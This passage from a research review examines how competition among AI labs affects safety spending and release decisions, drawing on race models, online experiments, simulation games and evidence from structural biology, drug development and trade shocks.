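| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs race, with κ twice as large | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The top row is an assumption that Gan based on a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which supplied the 18 months and the 75%. Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would put half of their compute into research. The 69 months is a result, but it depends on compute doubling every six months throughout, growing about 2,900-fold, while the labs do almost no capability research. In the model, the labs also ignore what they earn from customers along the way. The difference between 18 and 69 months shows that competition could matter a great deal under these assumptions, but it is not a forecast.

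The share of the extra danger attributed to the contest for the prize depends on the order of the calculation. When Gan removed the contest first, 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule disappeared. When he first made each lab count all the danger it caused, removing the contest accounted for only 39% of the gap, which gives an average of 65% across the two orders. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, the figures are 69% and 20%, with an average of 44%. The order matters because the contest and the labs' undercounting of danger multiply each other's effects. With three labs, counting only a third of the danger triples the weight of every private reason to hurry.

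*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a more extreme version of the same idea. If a catastrophe would harm both competitors equally, that harm cancels out of the conditions that decide when they move, so their timing depends only on the fear of coming second.

In Gan's model, if the prize rises from half to three quarters of the industry's value, labs raise their research share from 50% to 95%, the most the model allows. If the prize falls to a quarter, they cut the share to 8.4%. Adding a fourth lab also raises the share to 95%, at least if the total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds danger of its own, each lab may do less research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Because modest changes produce such large responses, the directions are more trustworthy than the numbers. Labs in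 the model also can't change their research share partway through the race, so it doesn't show what happens when a rival pulls ahead.

### One lab slows down alone

If one lab in Gan's model cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Smaller cuts by one lab achieve a similar share of what a common limit would. For example, if one lab cuts its research to 10%, the reduction is 30% of what it would be if every lab were held to that limit.

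In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that tries to be safer than Δ/e loses the race. According to UChicago Harris, however, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that if a company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan found that with three labs, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is more than three times what each lab would be worth without it, and by speeding up if it is less. In his baseline, the prize is exactly three times that value.

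Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit speed, so each lab's hurdle stays at 8.3% a month and the race continues. The audits could still lead labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share under a common rule, it would fall to 4.1%. The accord would then do much less than a binding limit on speed, though a fall of 21 percentage points is still large. The model doesn't show whether the audits would produce this increase in safety work.

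Gan had to assume what share of compute goes to safety research, because the labs in his model earn nothing from customers. A lab that could choose would move the compute that serves customers into safety research. His calculations therefore show how fast a lab goes at a given level of safety work, but not whether a sudden increase in competition makes it cut that work.

### When rivals hold back

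*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms over time, so it comes closer to describing a response to a shock. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances on its own at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' full speed. A disaster can't happen while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits, and the risk never falls as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

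A firm's profit grows at the rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at the rate β as its rival's capability rises, with α greater than β. "Racing" means that both firms always go at full speed. "Pacing" means that equally capable firms advance together, only as fast as safety does. The effective hazard, roughly the average disaster rate that racing firms face, determines which of these is an equilibrium.

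| Effective hazard | Racing | Pacing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | An equilibrium | Firms can't sustain it |
| Between the two limits | An equilibrium | An equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | An equilibrium |

When two firms both race instead of pacing, they gain 1 − g of extra capability per unit of time, and each unit of capability raises both firms' profits at the rate α − β. If the hazard is lower than that gain, they prefer racing even when they can trust each other. A firm whose rival always races compares the hazard with the larger gain from its own progress, α, so it will slow down alone only at a higher level of hazard. Between these two hazard levels, both firms would prefer to pace together, but each will race if it expects the other to.

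Even a small loss from slowing down alone can be enough to make a leader race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader prefers to race from the start, even though slowing down until its rival catches up and then having to race would earn it only 1.5% less.

The limits are proven mathematically, but nobody has measured α, β or the hazard for an AI lab, so we can't tell which row of the table applies today. The proof does show that greater danger, faster safety progress and more patience all make restraint easier. A lab that thinks its models are fairly safe has more reason to race.

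Different shocks have different effects here:

- **A larger reward for capability.** If α rises from 2 to 3 in the example, and the disaster rate is a constant 0.9 above the safe level, the limits become 1 and 1.5. Pacing is no longer possible.
- **Heavier losses from a rival's progress.** If β rises from 1 to 1.5 instead, the lower limit falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Pacing becomes possible at lower levels of danger, because racing together is now worth less to both firms.
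- **A rival that pulls ahead.** In the pacing equilibrium the laggard goes at full speed until it catches up. This adds no danger, because only the more advanced firm's capability counts. The leader waits for it unless the leader is already so far above the safe level that waiting would cost too much, in which case it keeps racing.

So in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lab that has just fallen behind can hurry without making disaster more likely, as long as the leader holds back. In Vickers's patent race, by contrast, the laggard reduced its effort. But Fudenberg and Koh's laggard never has to choose between speed and safety research, because safety advances on its own. The model covers labs' willingness to delay and doesn't include budgets.

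Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible, and starts to earn money and cause danger, only when the firm deploys it after a lag. The firm can then go at full speed unseen during the lag and build a lead that it keeps. Its rival can punish it only by racing from then on. If the hazard lies between the two limits and never rises above the upper one, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough.

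Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest lag in detecting a rival's racing at which pacing can survive. With the numbers in their example and a constant disaster rate of 0.9, that lag is about 0.61 units of time. At a disaster rate of 0.6, it is only 0.09. (The units don't correspond to months.) If the disaster rate is above the upper limit, pacing survives a lag of any length. A rival's release can therefore be a shock because it reveals that the rival was racing in secret, and the model predicts that the other lab will then race permanently. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the labs, such as METR, could shorten the lag.

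### Releasing early, or letting a rival go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when labs release AI, while the models so far are mainly about how fast they build it. In this model, two firms each have a new product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product at once and learn from the result, or test it for one period and then decide whether to release it. A firm that releases a safe product early keeps more than half of the market when the other firm enters.

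Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that both products have the same flaw, and that otherwise neither has one. A safe product with the whole market earns 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs 4.5 in liability. A test always detects the flaw, and both periods count equally. Releasing without testing loses money on average in the first period (0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1). The next table shows what a firm gains by releasing early instead of testing.

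| Market share that an early firm keeps | Gain if the rival tests first | Gain if the rival releases early | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.06 | 0.11 | Both release early |
| 60% | −0.02 | 0.03 | Both release early or both test |
| 55% | −0.06 | −0.01 | Both test |

Each firm expects to earn 0.40 if both test and 0.35 if both release early. If releasing before a rival wins a 70% share, both firms release early anyway, because each wants the larger share. At 60%, a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to, which Choi and his co-authors call a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out. At 55%, neither firm releases early.

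Poor tests can produce the opposite problem. If testing revealed nothing in this example, neither firm would ever release a product unless one of them first tried it on the market. At a share of 55%, the firm that goes first expects to earn 0.34 and the firm that waits expects to earn 0.36, so each would rather the other went first. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, because the firms would earn more in total if one of them went early. The delay may be good for the public, however, because a firm bears only part of the harm from an unsafe product.

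Choi and colleagues found that as the probability of a flaw rises, the market first has a race to the bottom, then too few firms enter, and finally no firm releases early, with or without competition. A race to the bottom is more likely when the products share flaws. If one firm's product is safe, its rival's probably is too, so the firm faces a serious competitor and gains more from a head start.

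Firms in this model make their first choice at the same time, so a sudden increase in competition takes the form of a new belief that a competitor is about to release. If a lab would learn more from its own tests than from the rival's launch, expecting that launch makes it more eager to release early. Otherwise, it has some reason to wait and watch. Good tests therefore don't guarantee caution, although they make waiting more useful. These results apply only to moderate harms, because the model assumes that a firm can stop the damage by withdrawing an unsafe product after one period.

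### Who gives up compute for safety

In the other paper, on dividing a lab's compute, Gan asks whether compute for extra safety research should come from capability research or from customers, and which choice hurts customers less for the same reduction in danger. Taking it from capability research slows that research, which gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that the lab will no longer need for research after the takeoff period. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get now.

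Whether taking compute from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research depends on how many of the freed chips customers could use later. In Gan's baseline, customers get 45% of the compute during the takeoff period. Afterwards, their share would stay at 45% if they could use none of the freed chips and rise to 95% if they could use all of them at once. Taking compute from customers sacrifices less only if their later share would be above 63.5%.

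If capability research starts with more than about 64% of compute, taking compute from it sacrifices less than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all the compute available. This threshold depends on the model's calibration. In one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so on those figures the compute should come from capability research. Taking more compute from customers also makes each further chip more valuable to them, which shifts more of the burden to research.

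In the baseline, customers give up about 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and the lab spends relatively more of the compute on safety early on. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder scenario. Also cutting capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point.

Gan's model has one lab and a regulator, and it represents the rival only as a rule that no advance in capability may come more than 12 months late. A rivalry shock would presumably tighten that deadline. If no delay were allowed, the lab would have to take all the extra safety compute from serving customers, and a lab that has just lost customers is unlikely to slow service for those who remain. The regulator in the model accepts slower service because it wants to reduce danger, but the lab's managers might leave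 safety research unchanged.

### When competition does not reduce safety

Even in Armstrong and colleagues' model, competition doesn't always reduce safety. A team chooses complete safety if it knows that its lead in capability is at least e, the level of enmity between teams. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability also choose complete safety if skill matters enough relative to risk-taking. With two teams and e = 0.5, they do so when capabilities range from 0 to at least 1.

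Competitors can also lower the stakes by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong's model a promise that the winner will donate part of any extremely large profits. This lowers e, because losing is less bad when some of the winnings go to causes the losers value. Suppose the winner gives away half, and teams consider the donation 40% as bad as a disaster. Then e falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and a team with a lead of 0.1 can raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.32. The promise has to be credible, and Bova and colleagues note that a company with such profits might be powerful enough to break it.

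In Gan's model of racing labs, the competitive pressure disappears if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, because no lab can get ahead. Each lab's research then affects how dangerous the whole industry is, so the labs choose the same pace as they would under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and omit some findings, and even a lag of a few months preserves some of the head start. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model does not account for.

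All these conditions weaken the reward for speed, but buyers can also create a reward for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, the agency bears the costs. Safety training reduces those costs, so a safer agency can win sales from its rivals, much as one with cheaper production could. Competition therefore generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit.

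The supplier, which corresponds to a frontier lab, has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. It earns money from safety only through the agencies' fees, which cover only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies, so it may invest too little. Tsoy also limits the model to lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic risks, whose costs would fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

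Buyers can also put pressure on labs directly. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay about Anthropic's hope that labs will compete on safety, describes customers getting upset about untrustworthy models and labs hurrying to fix them. Once one lab has a fix, the others come under pressure to find their own. Sudden competitive pressure therefore gives a lab a commercial reason to fix such faults when it is losing business because of them, but not when it is losing business to a more capable model.

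## Experiments and simulation games: how people act when they fall behind

A theoretical model can predict that a competitor who falls behind will give up, hurry or carry on as before, depending on its assumptions. Experimenters can instead put people in a race and watch what they do.

### A race with Safe and Unsafe moves

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked them to act as rival technology companies. The data did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered before collecting it. Players chose the risky option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, did not predict how they played. The results about falling behind come from exploratory analyses that the researchers devised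 after their hypotheses failed, so those results need to be tested on new data.

In each round, the two players simultaneously chose either a Safe move of 1 step or an Unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. An Unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more than a Safe one, whatever the rival did.

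A winner could lose everything earned in the race. The probability of this loss was the maximum risk multiplied by the winner's share of Unsafe moves. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. Players who tied faced the same kind of risk, but losers faced none.

| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both always play Safe | Expected points each if both always play Unsafe | Unsafe moves in the experiment |
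| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56.4% |

At the two higher risk levels, players chose Unsafe more than half the time, although a pair that always did so would earn far less than a pair that never did. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later. Its players chose Unsafe more often, but 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference was not significant in regressions that accounted for nationality and the pairing of players.

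### Copying a rival

The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round on. Most clearly, players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest regression, a player who had just played Safe and was in an average position had 1.84 times the odds of choosing Unsafe after an Unsafe move by the rival as after a Safe one (coefficient 0.607). If that player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival, the chance after an Unsafe move would be about 65%.

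Some of this may not be copying. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered statistical model allows for some pairs being more inclined to play Unsafe than others. In that model the coefficient is only 0.282, which multiplies the odds by 1.33, and it falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057).

Players also saw every move their rival made and how much risk the rival had built up. An AI lab sees a competitor's release but usually can't see how much testing the competitor skipped, so it has less to copy.

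### Being ahead or behind

The evidence that a player's position in the race affects their choices is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with lower odds of an Unsafe move (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). This fits the prediction from AI race models that a smaller lead reduces safety. But the result is barely significant, and it is not significant in the version of the analysis that leaves out players' first-round choices (−0.238, p = 0.113).

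The effect also depends on the player's previous move. For players who had just played Unsafe, an interaction term of 0.466 (p = 0.011) more than cancels the −0.296 coefficient. Adding the coefficients gives the following pattern.

| Previous round | Coefficient for each step ahead | Odds of an Unsafe move multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both played Safe | −0.296 | 0.74 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 0.92 |
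| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | 1.19 |
| Both played Unsafe | +0.205 | 1.23 |

Players who had just played Unsafe tended to play it again more often when ahead and less often when behind. Only the first row has its own published significance test, so the last two coefficients could be close to zero. The paper's title claims much more than these results show. When the regression estimates a single effect of position for all players, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play (+0.065, not significant).

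The true effect of position could be larger than these estimates. A player can get ahead only by playing Unsafe more often than the rival, and a one-step lead means the player has made exactly two more Unsafe moves. People who prefer Unsafe therefore tend to be in front, which could make leaders look reckless even if having a lead makes a given person more careful. Controlling for the first-round choice removes only part of this problem.

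The payment rule has the opposite effect. Losers faced no risk, so a player with little hope of catching up could collect the extra 1.4 points a round with almost no downside. That would lead people who were behind to play Unsafe more often, even if they didn't fear falling further back. Outside the game, an AI lab in third place can still do harm by releasing an unsafe model.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players imitate strategies that earn more. At a maximum risk of 90%, the most successful strategy is to play Safe first and then copy the rival's last move. They use the copying strategies to represent players who watch the gap, but none of the model's four strategies depends on position. The model's fit to the data is therefore evidence that players copy their rivals, not that they fear falling behind.

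The design also leaves out much of what makes AI safety a public problem, because players gambled with their own winnings and nobody outside the game could be hurt. They were individuals playing for a few pounds, with no safety team or board. Everyone had exactly one rival throughout, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself made people less safe. Nobody fell behind by chance, because each gap resulted from earlier choices.

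### Earlier experiments on effort

Other experimenters have assigned starting positions in races, but players could choose only how much to invest. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) asked 86 people how much they would invest if they started level with a rival and if they started a step behind. A computer then picked one of the two positions at random. The degree of competition determined whether tied players shared the 200 points that a leader would earn or got nothing.

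Under full competition, where level players got nothing, people who started level invested about 35% more in games likely to last many rounds and about 28% more in short ones. People who started behind invested about 20% less in long games and 42% less in short ones. Catching up was worth less to them, and a short game left little time to take the lead afterward. In long games under full competition, players who were behind bought roughly 24 percentage points of success probability per round and level players bought roughly 38, though players who were behind also got 30 points free.

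Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, ran 470 races with 94 people in Montreal. Players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2 in each round and raced to 16 points, and some started two or four points ahead. In the longer races, effort averaged 1.65 when players were tied, 1.47 when they were ahead and 0.84 when they were behind. Those who started ahead won about 95% of the time. In theory, players two or more points behind should have stopped making any effort. Players did reduce their effort when they were behind, but by less than predicted.

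These results agree with Vickers's patent race, in which competitors who fall behind reduce their effort. They disagree with the earlier laboratory test of Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, in which leaders did not invest more than close followers. Together, the experiments suggest that a lab that has just lost its lead by a small margin would keep working hard, while one far behind would do less. But they can't show whether either lab would cut safety work, because a company can spend less on research and still take more risks with what it releases.

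### Earlier experiments on risk

Experiments on risk-taking more often find that people gamble when they are behind. In Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel's *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (2018), 657 finance professionals and 432 students made investment decisions. Professionals who were doing badly took more risk when a prize depended on relative performance, and also when they only saw a ranking. Students reacted only to the prize. If people who run AI labs are like the professionals, losing first place on a benchmark could affect their decisions before they lose any customers, and experiments on students would not show this effect.

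People who are behind may take more risk even when they would win nothing by overtaking. *Social Reference Points and Risk Taking* (2023) set a peer's earnings in advance and showed them to participants before a risky choice. Participants took more risk when the peer earned more. Because the experimenters controlled the gap, participants' own earlier choices can't explain this result.

Lee and Wang (2012) showed in *Rational Long Shot in Dynamic Tournament with Interim Performance Feedback* that leaders also sometimes have good reason to choose risky tactics. In their experiment, participants chose the risky tactic 71% of the time when the theory recommended it.

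A loss can also make people more careful. Filippin and Gioia (2017), in *Competition and Subsequent Risk-Taking Behaviour*, found that men took less risk after losing a tournament than after getting the same low payment by chance. The tournament was already over, so a gamble could not reverse the result. The finding may not apply to a lab that thinks it can win its customers back.

### What happened in Intelligence Rising

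Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which, usually, two teams play governments and two play technology companies, all trying to develop advanced AI. Company teams divide a limited research capacity between capabilities and safety, so the game resembles reallocation inside a lab more closely than the experiments do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators saw in 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

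According to the facilitators, company teams often put most of their research into capabilities and left safety until the end, then rushed to develop the safety technologies they still lacked. Some told governments that safety was important and tried to get them to share the cost, while giving it low priority themselves.

No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Some players paused development earlier, and those games often ended better. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, for example by hacking its research. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could not respond this way because their only moves were Safe and Unsafe.

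This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. The three facilitators helped design the game, used their own judgement to decide the results of players' actions, and wrote the paper. They had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. There were no comparison games without a race, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not compare the safety work of leading and trailing teams. The game may also have discouraged delay, since teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when waiting would have left them no later turn in which to win.

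The players' backgrounds give the reports some weight. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and four were for groups from AI companies. Many of these players knew about the risks, but in the games their company teams still put off safety work. This shows at most how people act in a race, not that falling behind makes them act that way.

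### How to test a shock directly

A direct test could use the same Safe and Unsafe moves but put some players behind by chance. After the fourth round, a computer would pick some races at random and move one player forward two steps. The researchers would then compare the other player's next move with moves in races without a jump. Players would need to know that the jump was luck. Otherwise, they might think the rival had taken a risk and respond to that instead of to the gap.

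| Group | What happens after the fourth round | What the comparison would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undisturbed | Nothing | How people play without a shock |
| Surprise | The rival gains two steps | The total effect of the shock |
| Announced | The rival gains two steps, as both players knew it would | Whether surprise matters, or only the gap |
| Lost money | The player loses points by chance and the gap stays the same | Whether any bad luck has the same effect |

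Random head starts would show whether a leader that loses its lead reacts differently from a laggard that falls further back. The risk of an accident should apply to losers as well as winners, and an accident should also harm someone outside the race, for example by cancelling a donation to charity. A fuller version would give teams a fixed budget to divide among speed, safety research and testing, and let them sit out a round. Researchers could then see which activity's funding teams cut after the shock and whether they became less willing to delay.

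Such a test would need about 370 players in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in Unsafe moves from 56% to 66%. Each group alone would be larger than the whole sample Fernández Domingos and Han analyzed. The test would need this many players because only each player's first move after the jump gives a clean comparison. Later moves also depend on how the rival reacts.

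## Evidence from science and other industries

Scientists and companies compete for more than a few pounds, and some leave records of what they gave up to go faster. Most of these records are about the quality or direction of research, and a few are about safety.

### Rushed work on proteins

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets more of the credit. A scientist grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and fits a model of the protein to the pattern the X-rays make. Extra time spent on the crystals or the model usually makes the result more accurate. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether competition leads scientists to stop too early. They took 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and measured four things:

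- **Potential:** how often other papers were likely to cite the structure in its first three years, predicted from facts known beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein.
- **Competition:** whether a second team had already uploaded a near-identical structure when the first team's came out.
- **Speed:** the time between the X-ray session and the upload. This leaves out the growing of crystals, which is often the slowest step.
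- **Quality:** an index of how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits them and how many implausible angles it contains. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so scientists can't inflate them.

About 6% of low-potential structures (10th percentile) ended in a race, compared with about 10% of high-potential ones (90th percentile). Scientists also finished the high-potential structures sooner and to a lower standard.

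| Comparison | Time spent | Quality, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High against low potential, ordinary labs | 2.5 months less | 0.7 lower |
| The same, among one lead scientist's own projects | 1.5 months less (not significant) | 0.5 lower |
| The same, minus the gap among scientists who care less about being first | 4 months less | 0.4 lower |
| Human against other proteins, ordinary labs | 2 months less | 0.2 lower |

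Any extra difficulty in solving important proteins seems to explain little of the quality gap, which shrank by only a tenth when Hill and Stein controlled for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty. Human proteins offer another check, because scientists race to solve them more often for their medical uses, even though they are, if anything, slightly simpler than other proteins.

The best check uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish only 19% of their structures in journals, compared with 83% for other labs, so they lose less if another team finishes first. Their work was about as good as other labs' on unimportant proteins but clearly better on important ones, where they took slightly longer while other labs hurried. Their own quality was still somewhat lower on important proteins, either because they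 race a little too or because those proteins are harder in ways the controls miss. Hill and Stein subtracted this decline from the ordinary labs' decline to get the third row of the table, which they regard as a cautious estimate.

They also ran a survey experiment. They told some structural biologists that a rival was almost certainly working on the same project, and told others that probably nobody was. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. But their planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, were only 3.4% lower on a six-item index. Either people in a hurry take most of the time from elsewhere, for example by neglecting other projects, or they overstate how careful they would be. Scientists in other fields answered similarly, though only about 8% of those contacted completed the survey.

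Other teams later redid many of the poor structures, which closed about three quarters of the quality gap. On average, the best version appeared four years after the original. Improving a structure usually means starting again with new crystals, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein counted between 19,000 and 55,000 repeats, depending on the definition, and estimated that they have cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion in total since 1971. The true cost of racing could be lower, because some teams would surely have redone old structures anyway as equipment improved. However, the estimate also leaves out the losses from waiting for a usable structure.

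Of the evidence from outside AI, the protein-structure data is the closest parallel to a lab's decision about how long to test a model before release. It suggests that people who expect competition stop earlier, even when they are skilled and care about the work. But a bad structure hurts the scientist's own reputation, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on other people, so a lab could have less reason to hold back. A lab's mistakes are also harder to fix, because a second team can redo a protein structure but can't undo harm a released model has already caused. And the data covers projects that faced different levels of competition from the start, so it doesn't show what a team does in the month after competition suddenly increases.

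### Fear of being beaten

How much scientists rush depends on what they believe about their rivals, and these beliefs can be badly wrong. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 races in the same archive in which both teams had finished before either published. They compared what happened to the losing teams with the guesses of 915 structural biologists.

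| | What scientists expected | What the archive showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of being beaten between submission and publication | 25% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing anyway after being beaten | 66% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the chance by the loss gives a rough estimate of the expected loss at that stage, which is about 15% of a paper's citations by the scientists' guesses and about 0.6% by the archive's figures. If scientists set their pace by the larger number, most of the pressure they feel comes from overestimating the risk.

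In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein found almost no relationship between a structure's quality and whether a race actually took place, but quality fell where a scientist would have had good reason to expect one. Records of who competed with whom are therefore a poor guide to who felt threatened. Expectations also mattered in Bryan and colleagues' Covid-19 simulations.

Managers at AI labs may misjudge their rivals in the same way, but nobody has surveyed them. They have some advantages over a biologist, since they can test a competitor's model the day it comes out and watch their own sales. They know much less about what a competitor will release next month, and that is the kind of guess the biologists got wrong. An analyst who wants to know whether a release was a rivalry shock should look for what managers wrote or said about it at the time, because benchmark scores don't measure how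 frightened the managers were.

Some teams learned they had lost after collecting their X-ray data but before uploading anything. They took 1.3 years longer to finish than teams that were beaten after uploading. They added structures, wrote more about what the protein does and borrowed from the winner's result. Part of the 1.3-year difference may arise because slow teams are more likely to be beaten mid-project. Still, a team that has definitely lost no longer has a reason to rush, and it can do better by changing the project. An AI lab is rarely in that position, because it can always hope that its next model will win.

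### After a rival's breakthrough

Since July 2012, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given "breakthrough" status to some early drugs that look much better than existing treatments. Each award puts sudden pressure on competitors at a known date. In *Competition and Innovation Revisited*, Garfinkel and Hammoudeh studied how competitors responded. They followed 12,038 drug projects in phase II, the first trials of whether a drug works in patients, and recorded which ones went on to the larger and costlier trials of phase III.

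A competitor's breakthrough made no difference on average, but the effect depended on how many projects targeted the disease. Competing projects became 50% more likely to advance than similar projects that had not faced such a breakthrough when few projects targeted the disease, and 23% less likely when many did. This matches the reasoning behind Aghion and colleagues' inverted U.

Projects that shared a technology with the breakthrough drug advanced more often in both kinds of market. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh interpret this as companies trying harder when they are close behind. The companies could also have been learning from the drug, since the FDA had just signalled that the technology worked. Shares of companies with such projects did not fall on the news, which supports the learning explanation. It is similarly hard to separate competition from learning in other labs' responses to OpenAI's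 o1, because o1 showed them that reasoning models worked.

The study also found that companies moved resources between projects. A company with a large part of its portfolio in a crowded market became more likely to start new drug projects after a competitor's breakthrough there. There was weaker evidence that it pushed ahead with its other phase II projects in less crowded markets. Total research spending showed no clear change, so someone looking only at the company's accounts would have missed the shift.

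Companies that already sold a drug in the affected market were more likely to buy a competitor or a drug, and they spent cash and borrowed to compete. Companies with no drug on sale in that market saved their cash. By analogy, a lab with a popular product would probably defend it hard, while a lab without one would have more freedom to work on something else.

How far the drug evidence applies to AI labs depends on whether frontier AI is a crowded market, which isn't obvious. Only a few companies compete at the frontier, but they sell similar products and copy each other quickly. The drug companies' reactions also took a year or more to show. The FDA requires the trials, so a drug company in a hurry can drop a project or speed it up but can't skip phase III. An AI lab has far more freedom to decide how much testing to do before release, and the drug data don't show how companies use that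 freedom.

### After a surge of imports

After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its exports grew so fast that economists have used them to test how firms respond to sudden competition. *Trade Induced Technical Change?* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2016) found that Chinese imports led firms in twelve European countries to patent more, adopt more information technology and become more productive. By contrast, *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) found that US manufacturers facing more Chinese imports cut their research spending and patented less.

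The usual explanation is again the upside-down U. If American firms already faced strong competition and European firms faced less, more competition would discourage the American firms, while the European firms would have room to respond. This is plausible, but economists proposed it after seeing the results, and it would fit almost any pair of opposite findings.

Another explanation is that both studies measured competition for whole industries, although firms in the same industry can make very different things. *Escaping Product Market Rivalry Through Innovation* compares the product descriptions of American electronics firms with those of Chinese firms that started exporting to the United States between 2001 and 2003. Over the next five years, the American firms whose products most resembled the newcomers' patented more than the others. They took out more patents on products, as opposed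 to processes, and moved into technologies and lines of business that were new to them. The same data also reproduced the industry-level decline that Autor and colleagues had found. Both results can be true, because directly threatened firms may have patented more than other firms in their industry while the industry as a whole patented less.

Part of the disagreement may also come from statistics. In *On “Trade Induced Technical Change”*, Campbell and Mau found coding errors in one of the European study's checks. After they corrected the errors, Chinese competition had no statistically significant effect on patents. They also objected to taking the logarithm of one plus a firm's patents, a common way of handling firms with none. The electronics study does this too. *A reply to Campbell and Mau*, by Bloom and his co-authors, says the dispute concerns only one of their nine results. The other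 eight include the effects on productivity and information technology, and the finding that firms with more advanced technology grew faster and closed less often. So the evidence that competition made European firms modernise is stronger than the evidence that it made them invent.

A firm's starting position seems to affect how it responds to a shock even when no rival is involved. Chen and Ming (2022), in *R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion*, studied American manufacturing industries whose profits had suddenly dropped. The firms that had been doing the most research raised their research intensity, and those that had been doing the least cut back. The shock hit every firm in the industry at once, so it resembles a recession more than a rival's release.

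Frontier labs spend heavily on research and sell very similar products. If they behave like the firms in these studies, a rival's success should lead them to do more research and look for products that set them apart. But an import surge builds up over years and works mainly through low prices. It somewhat resembles the price war of summer 2026, but is less like a stronger model from Google. None of these studies measured safety, so they don't show whether testing at a lab that followed this pattern would improve, stay the same or get worse.

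### Where safety itself gave way

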